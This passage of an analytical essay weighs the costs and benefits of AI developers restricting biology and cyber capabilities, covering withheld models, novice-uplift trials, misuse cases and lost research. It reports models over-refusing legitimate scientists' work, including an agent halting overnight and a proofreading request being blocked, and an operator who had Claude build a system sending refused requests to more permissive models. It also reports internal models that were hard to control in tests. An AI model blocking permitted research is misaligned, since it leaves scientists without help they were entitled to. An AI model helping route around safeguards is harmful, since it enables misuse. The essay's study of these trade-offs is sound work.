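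Others felt misled. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. The current version of the policy, from July 2026, still makes some conditional promises. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate the work of top research teams, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed theirs. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing. Economic theory predicts that a developer will match a strict competitor if it takes a moderate share of the harm into account.

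### Holding back a model that would have sold

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up revenue it could easily have estimated when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, and was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the large increase in abilities had "led us to decide not to make it generally available". It gave the model to a limited set of partners, including Amazon Web Services, so they could strengthen existing software against such attacks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model, and it announced no plan to sell this one.

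A company that followed only its sales figures would not have chosen this delay. The attacks it prevented can't be counted, and most of the victims would have had no connection to Anthropic. The case is strong evidence against the simplest version of the under-restriction view, in which developers ignore whatever does not appear in their accounts.

The cybersecurity case applies only partly to biology. A wave of hacking would be noticed much sooner than a secret weapons project and would hit companies that buy Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would probably bear a larger share of the harm. Delaying a release also has a clear purpose in cybersecurity because it gives partners time to repair their software, which reduces the danger, while the human immune system can't be repaired in the same way. The delay was also short, since Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, followed in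 June, as *Behold Mythos!* describes.

By November some employees wanted to go further. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies doubted they could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe.

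These employees depend on the companies' success, so simple profit-seeking doesn't explain their views. They also see test results that customers never see, and may be reacting to experience with the models rather than to written scenarios. But this is a debate among staff, not a company decision, and much of it concerns whether people can control the models rather than what the models might teach an attacker.

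A company that keeps a model internal could still use it to write code and do research, so it would keep some of the benefit, while outside scientists would lose all of theirs. The company could therefore restrict public access too much and lose fairly little itself, while still exposing everyone to accidents with the internal model.

### Publicity and regulation as motives

A restriction can also benefit the company that imposes it. Nolan reports that some of GPT-2's critics suspected a publicity stunt, because calling a model too dangerous to release attracts headlines. The same suspicion fits Mythos Preview, since restricting it could suggest to potential customers that Anthropic had built something exceptional. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear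 practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's warning therefore had substance, even if it also helped the company's reputation.

The desire for publicity best explains a short, well-advertised delay of an impressive product. It can't explain filters that nobody notices, and it doesn't explain Fable 5's refusal to discuss mitochondria well, since that refusal made the product look bad.

The regulatory motive requires less guesswork because Anthropic stated it. In explaining its original policy, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to adopt safeguards first and then use its evidence to argue that other companies and governments should require them too. Such rules could protect the public from developers that have no safeguards, but they would also impose on competitors a burden that Anthropic already bears. A company that expects to gain from the rules its example encourages has a reason to restrict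 regardless of how much harm the restriction prevents, so it may restrict more than is best for society. This gain seems to have been small or slow to arrive, since Anthropic cited the lack of government action as one reason for promising less in its 2026 revision.

### Which decisions become public

These cases are not a fair sample of what AI companies decide. Most are known because the company chose to publish them.

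| Decision | Direction | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Restricted | OpenAI's announcement |
| Image rules, March 2025 | Loosened | Essay accompanying the launch |
| Competitor clause, April 2025 | Permits later loosening | Published policy |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Released despite unease | Users' reactions, then OpenAI's statements |
| Commitment to pause, February 2026 | Weakened | Anthropic's announcement |
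| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted | System card |
| Strongest internal models, November 2026 | Undecided | Reporting by Axios |

Companies tend to announce a decision when they can present it favorably. They describe a restriction as responsible and a loosening as making the product more precise or more useful. Jang expected readers to misinterpret the new image rules as lower safety standards. These descriptions may be true, but a company would give them even if they weren't, so its stated reasons are weaker evidence than actions that measurably hurt its own interests.

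Companies may not announce unflattering decisions. OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and if the effect had been subtle, few people outside the company would have known that testers had doubts. Small policy changes are also easy to miss. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new biological weapons. It then judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold. Its only explanation for the change was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to compare the two versions to learn whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach.

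Companies can also edit their published statements later. Mowshowitz's copy of OpenAI's passage on GPT-2 contains the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", which the page now replaces with "outsized caution". The page now also says that OpenAI "initially" did not release the model, while the copy lacks that word. OpenAI probably softened the passage after people criticised it. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such edits, found in August that OpenAI had replaced the Preparedness Framework with newer material among the featured resources on its safety page. This edit is minor and is not evidence that the rules changed, but few readers would have noticed it without a site that tracks edits.

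A company that says nothing about its restrictions can hide ones that are too strict as well as ones that are too loose. Mowshowitz, writing about the pause commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, preferred that Anthropic drop its promise openly rather than break it silently later. By the same reasoning, critics who punish companies every time they openly drop a commitment give them a reason to drop the next one quietly.

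All seven cases also come from two companies that publish long explanations of their safety decisions. These cases probably make the industry look more deliberate than it is, because a developer that never considers a restriction has no reason to publish an explanation for rejecting it.

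## Attempts to measure misuse and lost research

The companies' published decisions give little information about how much harm or how much research a restriction prevents. People who expect developers to restrict too little assume that nobody can measure the harm from misuse, while people who expect them to restrict too much assume that nobody can measure lost research. In 2026 several teams tried to measure one or the other, and their rough estimates replace some of the guesses in the rule for blocking.

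### Novices answering biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured how much language models help novices with hard biology problems done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written tests over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one longer programming task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

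The novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

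Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so someone who learned to use the models well could gain more than these participants did. But models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper behind the task, and suspect it replaced much of what a model could add. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. It still fits the economic point that blocking a model's help prevents less harm when an attacker can find the same help elsewhere.

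The models' safeguards seem to have hindered few participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some of these people may have met a refusal without mentioning it, since the team used AI models to look for such signs in what participants wrote. The models were also released in 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced the much broader biology blocks of Fable 5.

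The written results come from only ten people. Some participants had worked on testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than a typical novice.

### Novices in a laboratory

A person who can answer questions about virology may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill in the largest trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

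The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People with models succeeded about six days sooner. The team also tracked 22 smaller steps within the last four of the five tasks, including cell culture, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed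 at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success less likely.

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to establish whether models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence that there was no effect.

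Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish, about five times the actual share. This fits the view that people overestimate vivid dangers. But these experts and forecasters also predicted 12% for the group without models, nearly twice the actual share, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is.

Both teams used models from around the same time, so their results probably differ because the type of work differed. The models gave novices facts and plans, but much of the laboratory work depended on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

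A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But an attacker could study in the evenings, which the trial forbade, and could now use far stronger models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### From a trial to the risk of an epidemic

Both trials compared success with and without a model. Applying the rule for blocking requires estimating how much the model increases the chance that an attack succeeds, and that increase also depends on how likely the attack was to succeed without the model.

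The earlier illustration assumed that a harmless answer is worth $20, an attack does $10 billion of harm, and one in 100,000 people who ask wants to build a weapon. Under those assumptions, a developer should block the answer if it raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 2 in 10,000. The table applies the laboratory estimate to two assumed starting chances of success, and assumes that the uplift on a typical task holds for a whole attack.

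| Chance of success without the model | Added chance if uplift is 1.42 times | Added chance if uplift is 2.62 times | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | Answer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 in 10,000 | 16.2 in 10,000 | Block |

In this example, the starting chance matters more than whether the uplift is 1.42 or 2.62. A larger trial could measure the uplift more precisely, but no trial can ethically measure how often real attackers succeed. The record of past years doesn't help much either, because several years can easily pass without an epidemic even when the yearly risk is serious.

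Another approach is to ask experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk that someone develops a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This result doesn't show how much AI raises the risk, and the forecasts for the laboratory trial are a reason to be cautious about such predictions.

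### The five biology cases at Anthropic

Companies can also look for misuse among their own users. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five biology cases. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity, and a military research institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The company banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

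In another case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of the classifiers on stronger models, the researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest class of models for this work. Anthropic judged that the researcher gained little, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

The classifiers did not stop the work in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic explains that the project focused on weakening the virus. Another researcher built a collection of venom molecules to find painkillers and other drugs, although some of the molecules could also lead to paralysing agents. A third user redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe them vaguely in progress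 reports. Anthropic deliberately let the work on venoms and toxins through because it had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe.

All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the lone novice in Amodei's argument, who has the motive to kill but lacks the skill. They are better evidence that skilled researchers with state support will hide their identities and locations to use these models.

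The cases don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones. It came closer to a count by searching 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, where it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. But the search covered only users Anthropic could link to such institutions.

Some of this activity could count as either misuse or lost research. The operator of the chikungunya platform built a system that gave more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described as "over-refusal mitigation". If the same scientists had complained on a public forum, a reader might have counted them as honest researchers wrongly blocked by the safeguards.

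The chikungunya case also shows that a restriction can produce evidence about misuse. The blocked request led Anthropic to investigate and uncover the whole platform. If Anthropic had instead removed the knowledge from the model's training data, the user would have received a poor answer and the company might have noticed nothing.

### Scientists who report blocked work

Most of the direct evidence about lost research comes from individual scientists. One researcher was responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The researcher wanted to use the genetic differences between local strains to design parts of a vaccine, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher finished the designs and was ready to test them.

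Two companies' restrictions delayed this project but did not stop it. They would also have done little to stop an attacker equally willing to try DeepSeek. The chikungunya platform switched models in much the same way, so neither case supports the idea that attackers find it harder than researchers to replace a blocked model.

Other scientists describe larger losses in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. One had left Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, working overnight before a deadline, and it stopped with a biology warning. A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about how acidity changes inside infected cells. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States said the restrictions limited half of their work. Another user reported being restricted when asking only for help proofreading a finished manuscript.

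These accounts show what kinds of work the safeguards interrupt, but not how often. Angry people are more likely to post than people who quietly give up. Outsiders also can't check the original requests, and an attacker could give the same account.

Scientists may also misjudge how much they have lost. In the laboratory trial, participants without models became more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. The participants were novices, and experienced scientists may judge better, but the result is a reason not to take blocked users' estimates at face value.

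### The time that AI saves

A broader study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

Codreanu and colleagues asked about AI as a whole, including specialised scientific models, so the seven hours don't measure the loss from any one restriction. The figure also depends on what scientists believe they would have done without AI. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that the real time saved is the difference between two complete ways of working, each timed until someone uses the result. If a scientist drafts an analysis three hours faster but a colleague spends two hours finding its mistakes, the team has saved only one hour. Lijo cites a 2025 experiment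 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

Saving scientists time may also not lead to earlier discoveries. About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the delays have moved to physical experiments and to checking results. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also stresses that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. A model that supplies another idea adds little to a laboratory that already has more ideas than it can test.

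### A rough price for blocked research

The survey still allows a rough estimate. Suppose a developer's biology restrictions affect 10,000 scientists who each work 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time is worth $75. If the restrictions took away all seven hours a week from each scientist, the yearly loss would be 10,000 × 46 × 7 × $75, or about $242 million.

That is far too high if the scientists can still use AI for most of their work. Each row of the table adds another assumption to the ones above it. All the figures except the seven hours are invented.

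| Assumption | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Scientists lose all the time that AI saves them | $242 million |
| The restrictions affect only a third of that time | $81 million |
| A weaker or rival model recovers 80% of the loss | $16 million |
| Half of the remaining time would only have added to a backlog of experiments | $8 million |

The result falls by a factor of 30, although none of the assumptions is extreme. Better data on refusals would only partly help. The share of harmless requests that models refuse varies greatly between tests, and even exact data on fallbacks, such as the 85% reduction Anthropic reported for Fable 5, doesn't measure how useful the weaker model's answers were.

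The estimate could also be much too low, because it gives every hour the same value. Most blocked questions would have led to nothing important, but one might have led to a vaccine. If the restrictions had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of delaying a vaccine at a cost to society of $100 billion, the expected loss would be another $100 million a year. A survey of working hours will leave out such rare, very large losses, just as a list of detected misuse leaves out rare disasters such as an epidemic.

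If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a restriction that costs $8 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least about 1 in 1,200. A restriction that costs $242 million a year has to lower it by at least about 1 in 41. A developer could reasonably believe that its restrictions achieve the smaller reduction but doubt that they achieve the larger one. Better estimates of lost research could therefore change the right decision even if the risk of an epidemic remained unknown.

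### What access programmes could record

Some developers offer vetted scientists a less restricted model. Such a programme could also measure unmet demand, because each applicant describes a project and a need that the public model doesn't meet. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security and the purpose of the work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

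The number of applications would give a minimum count of scientists to replace the invented 10,000. Waiting times would show how long each project went without full help. If 1,000 scientists each waited ten weeks, the loss would be about $5 million under the first assumption in the table and $175,000 under the last. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, a developer could admit equally qualified applicants in random order and compare the progress of those admitted early with that of those still waiting. This would measure how much help scientists gain, as the laboratory trial did for novices.

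Developers could also learn from what happens to rejected applicants. The restriction did little harm to research if most of them finished the same project with other tools, and more if many abandoned it. A developer might discover applicants with false identities, which would be evidence about misuse.

Counting applications would still miss many of the people who lose most. Institutions request an application form through their account representative at OpenAI, but the Taiwanese virologist pays for a personal account and works at a university with no institutional one. The American student proposed letting individuals qualify through a yearly check of their identity, background and publications. Until such a route exists, a small number of applications may reflect narrow eligibility more than low demand. OpenAI could at least count the people who try to apply but can't.

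Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the number of applicants, the usual wait or the share it rejects. The public information about Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is mostly about timing, such as the enrolment of the first participants by 1 September. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures, so security is a weak reason to withhold them.

### Who pays for the measuring and who uses it

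AI companies fund much of the measurement of both misuse and lost research. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the laboratory trial. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Zhang and colleagues came mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

Companies also pay to measure the benefits. Besides the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Of the scientists who answered their survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These projects count against the claim that developers ignore their models' benefits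 to science. Evidence that scientists benefit from a model also helps the company sell it.

But records of successful use show little about how much blocking hinders research. None of Liao and colleagues' four main findings concerns blocked requests, and scientists who left because of refusals would send no more messages to study. Developers could learn more by asking independent biologists to review a random sample of blocked requests, estimate how much a full answer would have helped, and judge whether the fallback model's answer was good enough.

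Studies of use are much easier to repeat than trials of misuse. A company can analyse new conversations every month, and Codreanu and colleagues describe their work as the start of a continuing programme. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, by which time companies had released stronger models. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, but these depend on what it detects.

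Evidence about misuse reaches the people who set restrictions more directly than evidence about lost research does. Anthropic used what it learned from the five cases to improve its safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires a report on severe harm for each risky model but doesn't require an estimate of blocked research. This difference favours restriction when a company's safety committee first sets the rules, although complaints may have more influence later.

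People outside the companies may get evidence of misuse or lost research late or not at all. Bettelheim and Owens write that the American system now relies on voluntary consultations between AI developers and federal officials, and they report growing calls for the government to review new models itself. A reviewer who asked only for tests of misuse would lack evidence of lost research, as the companies' own committees do.
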